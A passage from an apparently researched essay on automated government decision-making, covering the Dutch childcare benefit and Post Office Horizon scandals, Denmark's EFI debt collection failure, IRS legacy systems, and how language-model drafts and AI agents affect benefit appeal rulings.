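The repayments became ruinous because of how officials and judges read the law. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 in a year, of which the benefit covered €10,000 and the parents owed €2,000. If they could prove they had paid only €1,500 of their share, the office demanded back the whole €10,000 instead of reducing the benefit in proportion. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so a caseworker who thought it absurd was at odds with the court's rulings.

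Parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that something was wrong years before the government accepted it. In 2017, a lawyer inside the authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate families, and the National Ombudsman also called for compensation. The dispute about a few hundred families became a national scandal only after members of parliament asked persistent questions and journalists reported on it.

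In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, found in 2024 that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and to the law. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, with more for those who could show greater losses. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for a full settlement.

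### Horizon

The Post Office is a state-owned company, and self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, software supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon added up each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash it should have. If a customer paid in £2,000 and a fault recorded it twice, Horizon would show £2,000 more than was in the till, and the branch would appear to have lost that money. Subpostmasters' contracts made them responsible for losses, and the Post Office treated shortfalls as their debts and often as evidence of theft.

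The software produced a number, and people took every later step. Auditors counted the cash, investigators interviewed the subpostmaster, and the Post Office could prosecute without going through the police. Judges and juries then convicted. Of the four cases, this one had the most people between the software's error and the final harm.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous eleven years. The average rose from about eight a year to more than fifty, which the Post Office could have noticed without understanding any code. Horizon might have exposed thefts that paper accounts had hidden, but when seemingly honest employees and shopkeepers suddenly appeared to turn to crime, the Post Office might at least have tested whether the software was wrong.

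Published totals of convictions and prosecutions vary. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that more than 700 branch managers were convicted and about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. The lower figure usually refers to cases that the Post Office brought itself, and the higher ones include cases brought by other prosecutors. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, the inquiry found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened.

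Subpostmasters reported faults from the early years, and the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published several subpostmasters' stories in 2009. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that a Fujitsu engineer had not told the courts about faults he knew of. The prosecutions had ended by 2015, but the Post Office kept defending Horizon until the High Court ruled against it in December 2019. An Act of Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in May 2024.

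The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that more than 14,000 people had been paid about £1,731 million in redress by 30 September 2026, and that 87 percent of the Horizon claims received have been settled. The government has also paid over £9 million to users of Capture, an earlier accounts program that ran from floppy disks, and has announced an investigation into other software that branches used before Horizon.

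The public inquiry published its first volume, on compensation and the human cost, in July 2025. In it, the chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty, even as they insisted it was accurate. The inquiry's subjects include what senior people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew, and when (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). In July 2026 Williams said the final report was still some months away. Rowe reports that the police are focusing on 15 suspects, have interviewed 12 of them under caution, and hope to send files to prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028.

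### Who had to prove what

A government that claims a debt or alleges fraud normally has to show that it is right. In each of these cases, the software produced a claim and the citizen had to disprove it.

Robodebt's claims went back to the financial year 2010–11. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from five or six years earlier, perhaps from a café that had since closed. Before the scheme, the department could have requested the records itself, and it had legal powers to make employers provide them. Under Robodebt, it could skip that work and still raise a debt against the recipient. The less evidence the recipient had, the more likely the department was to use averaging. People with chaotic working lives, for whom averaging was least accurate, therefore also had the most trouble avoiding it.

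In Michigan, failing to respond could count against a claimant. Dutch parents had to document every payment to a childminder, and a small gap could cost them the whole year's benefit. Horizon was harsher in one respect, because the evidence that could have cleared a subpostmaster was in Fujitsu's records, which she had no way of searching.

Shifting the burden of proof saves an agency money even if its software works well. If it sends 1,000 letters and checking each case would take an official two hours, leaving the checks to the recipients saves 2,000 hours of staff time. Some recipients who owe nothing will pay because they have lost their records or are frightened. The agency will count their payments as money recovered, so these errors will look like successes until somebody examines individual cases.

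The same problem partly remains in the compensation schemes. Claims under the Horizon Shortfall Scheme require evidence that a shortfall more likely than not occurred, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters*. Some such requirement is probably unavoidable when £75,000 is on offer, but many records are incomplete or no longer exist. The department has promised the Post Office guidance on how to look for evidence, and says the test may sometimes require less than it would elsewhere.

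### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made things harder still for Horizon defendants. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer records out of criminal trials unless the prosecution could show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Gazette describes how the Post Office lobbied against this rule, since a prosecution might fail just because its evidence did not meet a technical requirement. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing section 69, and Parliament later did so.

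That left a presumption from the common law, which is judge-made law. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) states it as "that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary". The prosecution still had to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, but it could put Horizon's figure before the jury without first proving that Horizon worked. If the defendant produced evidence of a relevant fault, the prosecution had to answer it.

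Defendants could rarely show that the software was at fault. A subpostmaster needed Fujitsu's technical records to find a fault, but to persuade a court to order their disclosure, she had to explain what she expected to find, which was difficult without having seen them. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that subpostmasters were not IT experts or forensic accountants, and calls rebutting the presumption that the computer was working properly "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive", especially in private prosecutions. One of its examples is Seema Misra, who went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

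The presumption was probably not the main cause of the convictions. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, often to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge, so no jury in their cases considered whether Horizon worked. At Misra's trial, a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence in support of the system, and the Post Office could presumably have found someone at Fujitsu to vouch for it under the old rule. But the presumption made it easy for courts to accept Horizon's reliability without question and for the Post Office to avoid investigating it.

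Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. More than a year later, Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a member of the House of Lords asking what had come of it. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes a minister saying work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

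In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. Courts would have had to be reasonably satisfied that such evidence was reliable, unless nobody challenged it or nobody could reasonably challenge it. She withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister, who wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. In the same debate, as Parallel Parliament records, Lord Arbuthnot said that this "leaves in place the absurdity" of the presumption, and asked whether civil courts would get new rules.

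The best argument for keeping some presumption that computers are reliable is that they now produce evidence in nearly every case. If prosecutors had to call an engineer to confirm every phone bill, trials would take far longer and guilty people might escape on technicalities. But Chakrabarti's amendment would have required proof only after a reasonable challenge, which answers much of this concern. Parallel Parliament also records Arbuthnot's point that criminal courts have kept working in France, Germany and India, which ask for more proof of reliability, according to a letter from the minister.

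Neither version solves Misra's problem unless defendants can examine the system. Baroness Kidron asked in March how a person harmed by a glitch would make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. New procedural rules could require early disclosure of known faults, which might help more than abolishing the presumption without requiring disclosure.

### Could anyone have stopped it?

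The table compares the point at which warnings became public with the point at which the practice ended.

| | What people still decided | Public warning | End of the practice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Whether to use averaging, and how to respond to lost appeals | Heavy criticism by the end of 2016 | November 2019 | About 3 years |
| MiDAS | Some fraud cases, and whether to let software decide the rest | Lawsuits in 2015 | August 2015 | Months |
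| Dutch childcare benefit | Whom to pursue, and how strictly to read the law | Ombudsman's report in 2017 | Court rulings of October 2019 | About 2 years |
| Horizon | Whom to investigate, prosecute and convict | *Computer Weekly* in 2009 | Last prosecutions by 2015 | About 6 years |

If officials had been unable to control these systems, there should be cases in which they tried to stop them and failed. There is no sign that this happened to the leaders of any of the four organisations. The Australian government stopped relying on averaging alone when it decided to. Michigan's agency stopped using MiDAS to make the decisions. The Post Office could stop prosecuting at any time, even if it could not repair Horizon without Fujitsu. With Universal Credit, by contrast, officials at least claimed that a correction would mean rebuilding the software.

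People lower in the hierarchy really did lack control. A Dutch official who received a file did not know why the model had flagged it. Subpostmasters had to use Horizon and could not inspect it. Staff at an Australian benefit office could see that a debt made no sense but could not change the law or the scheme. "Loss of control" therefore accurately describes the position of many individuals. It also helped the errors spread, because the people closest to the errors could not correct the system that caused them.

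Whether senior officials chose not to act depends on what they knew. The evidence is strongest for Australia, where legal advice came before the scheme began and tribunal decisions came throughout the time it ran. The Dutch authority had its own lawyer's advice in 2017. The Post Office had the barrister's warning in 2013, but how far up the organisation such warnings went is a question for the inquiry's final report. Michigan is harder to judge because its agency stopped fairly quickly once the lawsuits began, but then contested compensation for years.

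Robodebt and the Dutch case also fit the idea that leaders were carrying out a policy. Australian ministers wanted savings from welfare, Dutch politicians wanted to be tough on fraud, and for some time both got what they wanted. They wanted it enough to accept a method without checking whom it would hit, though this does not mean they wanted innocent people to pay. In the Netherlands, parliament and the courts shared that outlook, so a caseworker with complete control over the software could still have ruined a family by applying the law as the judges then read it.

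The policy explanation fits Horizon badly. No minister or executive set out to find shopkeepers to prosecute, and the government gained nothing from false shortfalls. The Post Office did have reasons to protect an expensive system and its own reputation. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending the indefensible. He said it was also opposing the first Capture appeal, in which the convicted subpostmaster had died and an elderly husband was waiting for the result.

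These cases give only limited support to the claim that officials lose control before machines become autonomous. Front-line staff and citizens lost control, but leaders could still decide whether to keep using the software. Leaders often lacked a reason to find out whether the system was wrong, because its errors harmed other people.

### An unfair sample

All four cases are famous because they went badly, so we can't tell from them how often government software fails. Governments rarely hold inquiries into systems that work, such as the one that pays Norwegian child benefit on time. Some serious failures may also have gone unnoticed, particularly where each person lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

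The selection of cases affects both the apparent failure rate and how often officials appear to catch their own errors. If officials find a wrong rule and correct it within days, there is no scandal to study. In every case here, claimants, lawyers or journalists had to force the issue. Even if 96 of every 100 agencies corrected their own errors quickly, the other four could still look exactly like these cases.

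Inquiries can also treat a warning as decisive when it may have been one of dozens at the time. They can demand years of emails, and in a large department somebody has nearly always objected to a new scheme, even one that went on to work well. The number of warnings is a fair defence for an official who missed a single memo in 2014, but a much weaker one for a department that kept losing the same argument before a tribunal.

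Researchers would get a better sample by following every automated system that a government runs, whether or not anyone complained about it. For every fault, they would record who found it, how many people it had affected and how long the correction took. They could then do the same for work that officials still do by hand, where a mistake may affect only one family and never reach a newspaper.

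## Why can an administration not simply go back?

When Australia stopped relying on income averaging and Michigan ended its automatic fraud findings, both could go on paying benefits as before. Giving up the software that does an agency's main work is much harder and more expensive, even for a minister with the legal right to order it. The staff who once did the job by hand may have left, and those who remain may face far more cases than they could decide themselves. The agency may no longer know exactly which rules its software applies. A supplier may hold the code or the data formats, or employ the only people who understand them.

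The effect of volume is the easiest to estimate. In the middle of the last decade, Dutch computers decided about 9.9 million tax returns a year. At 20 minutes each, officials would need 3.3 million hours a year, the work of about 2,060 people at 1,600 hours each. The Netherlands could afford to employ that many people, but it could not find and train them in the few weeks after a breakdown. Software also creates some of the volume. The British Parliament would probably never have asked clerks to recalculate every Universal Credit payment each month from employers' wage reports. Because the standardisation loop adapts laws to computers, an office that went back to clerks would probably also need simpler laws.

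### Denmark switches off its debt collection

Denmark switched off a system of this kind, a debt collection system called EFI. Until 2005, several authorities collected debts owed to public bodies, according to a ministerial answer to Folketinget, the Danish parliament. The state and municipal tax administrations then merged into one authority, SKAT, which planned EFI as the single system for collecting these debts. Københavns Kommune, the City of Copenhagen, notes that EFI was due in 2007 but did not start until 2013. Before the launch, the minister told Folketinget's tax committee that arrears were still rising, and that SKAT had not made the planned efficiency gains because EFI was late.

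EFI calculated how much a debtor could afford, imposed payment plans and arranged for employers to withhold money from wages. Folketinget's *Rapport om legalitetsanalyse af EFI-delsystemfunktionaliteter* (2015), a legal analysis of these three functions, lists errors that directly or indirectly involved the calculation of what debtors could afford. An error in that calculation can affect later steps. If the software leaves out a debtor's rent, for example, it will overestimate his spare income, and his employer may then deduct too much from his pay every month.

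The government's lawyers concluded that parts of the automatic collection could be unlawful, and SKAT stopped it in September 2015. In a technical analysis, the consultancy Accenture found significant deficiencies in most of the areas it examined. It recommended discontinuing both EFI and a related system, DMI, and looking into a minimal temporary replacement.

DKNYT's *Kommuner vil overtage SKATs gældsopkrævning* ("Municipalities want to take over SKAT's debt collection") quotes Benedikte Kiær, the mayor of Helsingør, who said that the municipalities had been far more effective at collecting debt and would like the task back. But the merger had happened ten years earlier, and the task stayed with the state.

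Debts to the state rose by 19.3 billion kroner between June 2015 and June 2016, to about 91.7 billion, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Danes owe the state over 90 billion kroner on unpaid tax* (2016). The shutdown cannot explain the whole increase, because arrears were already growing before EFI existed. Money also kept coming in. Gældsstyrelsen's *Årsberetning 2018*, the annual report of the agency that now collects the debts, gives average receipts of about 600 million kroner a month in 2018, compared with 450 to 500 million before the shutdown. The 2018 receipts came partly from voluntary payments and partly from deductions from sums the state owed the debtors. Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, still concluded that the tax ministry's management of collection that year was not economically sound.

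Repairing the records took longer than restoring the income. Caseworkers had to check debts one at a time, because a data error could make an expired debt look new or leave a bankrupt company listed as a debtor. In this way Gældsstyrelsen (2019) cleared 325,000 debts, worth 4.1 billion kroner, for lawful collection. In 2020 its staff reviewed 671,756 claims by hand, well above the target of 400,000. It also had about 22,000 reopened cases, and had closed fewer than half of them by the end of that March. A minister told Folketinget that the work was more complex than expected because large parts of the debt records contained errors beyond the problems with expired debts under EFI.

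Debts lapse if the state waits too long to collect them, so parliament changed the law to give the agency more time. By 2021, parliament had postponed the expiry of claims until 2024, according to a Folketinget finance committee paper. Some debtors remained liable for longer because the state's software had failed.

The same paper describes DMI, one of the two systems that Accenture had advised Denmark to discontinue, as an interim system that had to keep running alongside its replacement for as long as DMI contained any claims. The Local's *Danish agency criticised for failure to collect child support debts from abroad* (2023) reports that in 2023 DMI still held a lot of debt and could not handle deductions from wages. At the end of that year, more than eight years after the shutdown, the agency still could not collect some claims because of doubts about their validity or data quality (Gældsstyrelsen's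 *Årsrapport 2023* (2024)).

### Rules that nobody can extract

EFI was only two years old when it failed, and outside experts could still analyse it and list its errors. In the two Dutch systems that handle child benefit and income tax, however, Zouridis and colleagues found that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process. Programmers had added to both systems for years and modernised only the outside, and some of the rules were built into the digital forms that citizens complete.

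Suppose a supplement is only for people over 21, and the online form hides the question about it from anyone younger. The program that calculates the supplement then does not need to check age. Someone who reads that program to find out the rules will miss the age limit, and if the agency replaces the form, it may start paying the supplement to 19-year-olds.

Going back to the statute would solve only part of this problem. Caseworkers would get many cases right, but they might decide differently from the software on any point that the law left to the software's designers. The agency would then treat two people in the same position differently, without knowing which it had treated correctly.

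Past decisions are also hard to undo. The law often requires an agency to correct an error from the date it occurred, but the Dutch systems could not always do so. Some withdrawn decisions stayed on file with only a note attached. The note helps an official who opens the file, but another agency's computer may read only the old decision.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, warned in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that nobody understands all of a large program after many people have modified it over the years and its original programmers have left. Organisations nevertheless build their work around the program until they cannot remove it without crippling everything else. Weizenbaum thought that they had more choice at the start than they later believed. For example, the United States could have responded to its growing welfare caseloads by changing the welfare system,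 perhaps with a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a set level. Instead, computers allowed it to keep the existing system and run it on a larger scale.

### Sixty years of the Individual Master File

The most expensive example is probably the Individual Master File, which holds the tax accounts of individual Americans and dates from the 1960s. Almost all software at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) depends directly or indirectly on its output. The file's software is written in COBOL and assembly language, old programming languages that few programmers still learn. The IRS abandoned its first attempt to move the data to a new system in 2009, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*.

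A second attempt began the same year. It had cost $2 billion by September 2024 and was due to be completed in fiscal year 2028, according to *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. One important stage had slipped by nine years, from 2014 to 2023.

Even a system that is nearly ready can be expensive to switch on. The IRS considered moving to a new processing engine before the 2025 filing season but decided to wait until after it. The delay could cost up to $70 million, according to a watchdog's audit cited in Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The caution was understandable, because a mid-season failure could have delayed refunds for millions of people.

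In March 2025 the IRS paused its modernisation programmes. An official said the agency wanted to reconsider its approach in light of new AI technology (Reuters' *US IRS pauses modernization investments to evaluate AI technology* (2025)). GAO later reported that the IRS planned to replace its 23 existing programmes with nine new initiatives, and that many projects remained on hold or had been cancelled.

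Work on the Master File did continue. The *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* reports that the new engine has run two critical processing jobs since mid-2025. Programmers are translating others from assembly language into Java, a widely used modern language, and extracting the logic from the old code for reuse. Rules buried in code can therefore be recovered, at least in part, but the IRS has spent well over a decade recovering these and has not finished.

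The IRS has had similar trouble with the software its staff use to manage cases. It has more than 60 such systems and set up a programme in 2015 to consolidate them. Ten years later it had not decommissioned any, according to an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, TIGTA (TIGTA's *Although Enterprise Case Management Modernization Has Begun* (2025)). By then the programme had cost at least $634 million. However, the IRS's investment plan lists one case platform, Entellitrak, as retired in fiscal year 2025.

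### When the people leave

The IRS also says in its plan that fewer and fewer new staff know the old programming languages, and that the employees who do are old enough to retire. In 2025 the government encouraged staff to leave, and 17,047 employees, about 17 percent of the workforce, left through resignation and early-retirement programmes, according to GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026). TIGTA figures reported by FedScoop show that the number of IT staff fell from 8,504 in October 2024 to 7,135 about a year later.

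The losses had little effect at first. The IRS had required staff who handled returns and calls to stay until the 2025 filing season ended, and its performance that year was similar to the year before. GAO's *2026 Filing Season* (2026) found that in 2026 the IRS again processed about 98 percent of the returns it received, but took a month on average to process an individual's paper return, about twice as long as in 2025. The IRS said some processing systems had been unavailable, partly because staff losses had delayed programming updates. It also had new tax provisions to implement, so the departures may not explain the whole delay.

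Electronic returns, which software mostly processes, evidently kept moving after thousands of people had left, but paper processing slowed. An agency would need its paper process if its electronic systems failed. Managers who look only at the overall figure of 98 percent could easily miss the slowdown.

Hiring replacements does not immediately bring the knowledge back. A GAO official told Bloomberg Government (*GAO Finds IRS Could Improve Staffing, ERC Administration*) that the IRS could not easily replace the senior IT staff who had left, so junior colleagues took over their tasks. The IRS withdrew some of its resignation offers to bring people back. That works only while former staff are available and willing to return, which is much more likely after a few months than after the ten years between Denmark's merger and the end of EFI.

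### What the supplier keeps

An agency can also lack skills because it never developed them. Rosie Collington's *Disrupting the Welfare State?* (2022) argues that digitalisation in Denmark, often held up as a model of digital government, went together with a decline in the public sector's own capacity, because the state relied on private firms to develop and run its systems. A study of one country cannot fully separate the effect of digitalisation from that of outsourcing, since a government could also digitise with its own programmers. This distinction makes little practical difference to an agency that has already let its programmers go.

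EFI shows how difficult it is to hold a supplier responsible. In 2016 the Danish tax minister demanded compensation from KMD, part of the consortium that had delivered the system. He conceded that SKAT was partly responsible, while KMD called the claim unreasonable (The Copenhagen Post's *Danish tax authority demands huge compensation figure from IT firm* (2016)). The ministry sued for 692 million kroner and settled for 200 million, half in cash and half as discounts on other contracts, according to DKNYT's *KMD betaler 200 mio. kr. for det problemramte EFI-system* ("KMD pays 200 million kroner for the troubled EFI system"). The discounts had value only if the state kept buying from KMD. For the replacement, the state turned to another private company, Netcompany, whose own account, *Helping Danish authorities recover billions of DKK in public debt*, is naturally favourable.

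Suppliers can also influence policy before a system is in use. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that American agencies often acquire machine-learning systems as if they were ordinary purchases. The supplier then decides what the system should predict or which errors matter most, without the public participation and reasoned explanation that administrative law expects of policymaking. Citron made a similar complaint about programmers who change rules while coding them. An agency that later wants a different policy may also have to renegotiate a contract and pay for the change. The Post Office needed Fujitsu to repair Horizon, and any change to Catalonia's RisCanvi depended on one outside consultant.

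In 2026, the IRS sent about half of its paper returns to outside companies for scanning. Its previous scanning contract had ended in May 2025, and it relied on a one-year bridge contract with an option to renew each month. Officials told GAO that they were unsure how many staff they needed to process returns, partly because they had no long-term contract and did not know how much scanning there would be (FedScoop). The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, recommended a full comparison of the costs and risks of outside and in-house scanning, but the IRS did not adopt the recommendation. Outside scanning may well be cheaper, but without that comparison the IRS has no good way of knowing what it would cost to take the work back.

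Artificial intelligence could deepen this dependence. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a provider might go bankrupt, lose interest in a product or neglect its security, and that a system a government cannot do without could be used to blackmail it. These are possible dangers, whereas recent American audits mostly document a more ordinary weakness. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025. The inventory omitted several tools the IRS had contracted for to help build criminal cases, and more than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the IRS was supposed to benefit (Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*). GAO also found that the IRS had cut staff without a plan to fill its gaps in AI skills. Such an agency will find it hard to judge a supplier's work and even harder to replace the supplier.

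### Agencies that did replace their systems

Administrations can sometimes end their dependence on an old system. In 2019 GAO listed the ten old federal systems most in need of modernisation. By February 2025 agencies had finished replacing or modernising three of them, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). The three belonged to the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense (FedScoop). Four more were due within a few years, two would take at least five, and one had no completion date. Three out of ten in under six years is slow, but GAO had chosen the worst cases, so agencies probably do better with ordinary systems.

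A replacement can also be worse than the original. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records and abandoned the first three attempts. In 2023 it paused the fourth after installing the new system at five medical centres, where veterans and clinicians said it did not meet their expectations. GAO reported in 2025 that users at those centres were still generally dissatisfied, although less so than before. Keeping an old system that works can be sensible, provided the agency still has people who can maintain it.

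Denmark eventually restored automatic debt collection. By 2021, according to the government's paper for the finance committee, the replacement for EFI was lawfully running fully automatic processes for the collection measures that raise the most money. In the meantime, the agency's caseworkers had learned to judge hundreds of thousands of debts individually, rebuilding a skill that automatic collection was supposed to make less necessary.

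The IRS has reduced its dependence on specialists in a smaller way. Its programmers built a layer of software that lets other employees read and write the Master File's records without special training (Nextgov, *IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season*, 2024). This made it easier to add new features, but the old file still runs underneath and still needs people who can repair it. Translating the code into Java should help more, since Java programmers are easier to hire. The agency also plans to put the team that maintains the old file in charge of the new engine, so that people who understand the existing rules will work on the new system, provided they stay long enough.

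## What changes when software drafts, advises and acts?

The IRS can test its translated code by running the same accounts through the old and new systems, because both apply fixed rules and should give identical results. Language models and AI agents are harder to test, because their answers can vary and there are no written rules to compare them with. An appeal about unemployment benefit shows how this changes an official's work.

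Suppose a woman resigns from a shop and claims unemployment benefit. The agency refuses, because the law excludes people who leave a job without "good cause". At her appeal hearing she explains that the shop had cut her hours from 35 a week to 12, and she hands in an email in which she complained about the cut. An official called a referee has to decide whether she had good cause.

### One appeal, four kinds of software

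A rule-based system can handle only part of this appeal. It can check that she met the deadline, and it can refuse anyone whose file contains the code for "resigned". The referee sees the result and, in a well-documented system, the condition that produced it. The same file always produces the same result, so a tester can use invented claimants to look for wrong rules. An error can come from a rule or, as in this case, from data that omit the cut in hours.

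A risk score might estimate her chance of winning, so that the agency can hear the strongest appeals first. The referee sees a number and can check the data behind it, and a statistician can check whether appeals scored at 20 percent succeed about 20 percent of the time. Neither check shows whether this appeal deserves to succeed. The same data normally give the same score until someone changes the model. Many errors come from the past cases used to build the model. If claimants without lawyers used to lose even when they were right, the model may give her a low score for having no lawyer.

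A language model can draft the whole ruling, with reasons, from the transcript and the documents. The referee can look up each law it cites and compare each fact with the file. Omissions are harder to catch, because a draft that ignores the email may still read well, and the referee will notice the gap only if he reads the file himself. The same file can also produce different drafts, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, make the general point that a model with fixed rules may offer one recommendation, while a model that works with probabilities can offer several. An agency can usually turn the randomness down, but a new version of the model may still produce a different ruling on the same appeal.

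An AI agent could request the shop's wage records, look for similar cases, write the ruling, restart the payments and send the letter. The agency decides whether the referee sees every step, only the letter, or a log that he opens when someone complains. The agent may take different steps if it runs twice on the same appeal. An error can enter at any step, and later steps build on it. For example, the agent may fetch records for the wrong branch of the shop, where nobody's hours fell, and write a careful and consistent ruling based on them.

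| | Fixed rule | Risk score | Language-model draft | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the referee sees | A result, perhaps with the condition behind it | A number | A ruling with reasons | Whichever steps the agency chose to show |
| What someone can check | The rule against the statute | The data, and accuracy over many cases | Citations and facts against the file | The log and the records used, if the agency keeps them |
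| Same input, same output? | Yes | Normally, until the model changes | Not always | Not always, and the steps may differ too |
| Where errors enter | The rule or the data | Past cases, or the choice of what to predict | Missed documents, wrong law, invented facts | Any step |

Unlike a score, a draft gives the claimant written reasons they can dispute. If the reasons leave out a relevant email, for example, the claimant can point that out. But the model also generates those reasons, and they may not describe what actually led to the result.

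The variation between drafts is a problem for equal treatment. If an agency ran the same appeal through the software ten times and got eight refusals and two approvals, the claimant's benefit could depend on which draft the referee opened. Human referees also disagree, so the software may be no worse than the office it replaces. Its variation is easier to measure, because a referee can't hear the same appeal ten times without remembering the earlier hearings.

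### What the American inventory counts

The United States publishes an annual list of federal uses of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, released the latest list on 14 April 2026. It contains 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were deployed or being piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

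Estimates of the list's growth depend on the total used for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105 percent, from 1,757. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, gives 69 percent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. A Brookings researcher told FedScoop that the growth probably reflects new uses, better reporting and a large jump at NASA.

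Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the list includes uses that agencies are still developing or buying ("pre-deployment"), limited pilots, systems in operation, and uses that agencies have dropped since the previous year. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the uses whose stage agencies reported were in pre-deployment or a pilot. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) object to how many of the entries would hand sensitive government functions to AI. This is a fair warning about agencies' plans, but a plan does not show that an agency has already handed a function to AI.

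The list also leaves out much software. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so an American version of Robodebt's income averaging would not appear. Agencies may also report some routine uses collectively, including first drafts of documents, summaries of long reports and computer code. A department where 10,000 people draft letters with a language model could report that use once. The guidance exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from the inventory.

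Agencies labelled 445 uses, about 12 percent, as "high-impact". OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines a use as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Decisions about benefits normally fall into this category, and a use can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. The agency must test the AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and offer people human review and a chance to appeal. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer has certified them.

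Brookings reported that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required risk information. An outsider cannot tell from a blank field whether the safeguard is missing or just unreported.

The phrase "principal basis" narrows the rules, which in 2024 also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. Of the uses Brookings could match across the two years, 32 lost their earlier designation, including tools that help FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

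A language model's drafts may or may not be the principal basis for a referee's rulings, depending on how he uses them. They are if he signs 98 out of 100 after a glance, but hardly if he rewrites half of them, even though the software and his legal authority are the same in both cases. An agency would have to watch how its officials use the drafts to know which case applies.

### A ruling in five minutes

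Nevada plans to let a model draft rulings on unemployment appeals, and the state approved a contract with Google for the tool in August 2024. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) explains that the tool compares the transcript of each Zoom hearing with state and federal law and relevant cases, then recommends a decision. A referee verifies the findings and the law.

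*Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award application by Nevada's employment agency, DETR, claims that the agency's AI tool for unemployment appeals had cut the time to a decision by up to 75 percent. Yet in March 2026 the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. So the 75 percent probably describes tests rather than real claimants' waiting times. In some tests the tool cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed, but teaching the AI to make accurate rulings was taking much longer than expected.

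The agency's own estimates suggest that the time saved depends on how carefully referees check. A ruling takes from ten minutes to several hours without the tool. With it, a ruling takes 15 to 35 minutes, made up of five for the tool and 10 to 30 for human review. The simplest appeals would therefore take longer than before. The tool would save at least 2 hours and 25 minutes on a three-hour appeal, but only if a referee can check it in half an hour. Much of the three hours presumably went on reading the file, which is also how a referee would find a document that the tool had missed.

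The contract requires the tool's decisions to be correct in 90 percent of cases, as judged by state workers. A tool that just met that standard would produce 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. Allegheny County's hotline workers rejected 43 percent of mistaken "mandatory" labels. If referees caught the same share of wrong drafts, 57 wrong rulings would remain. Hotline workers do a different job, so this is only an illustration. Ninety percent may be close to what people achieve, so it would help to know how often two referees disagree about the same appeal.

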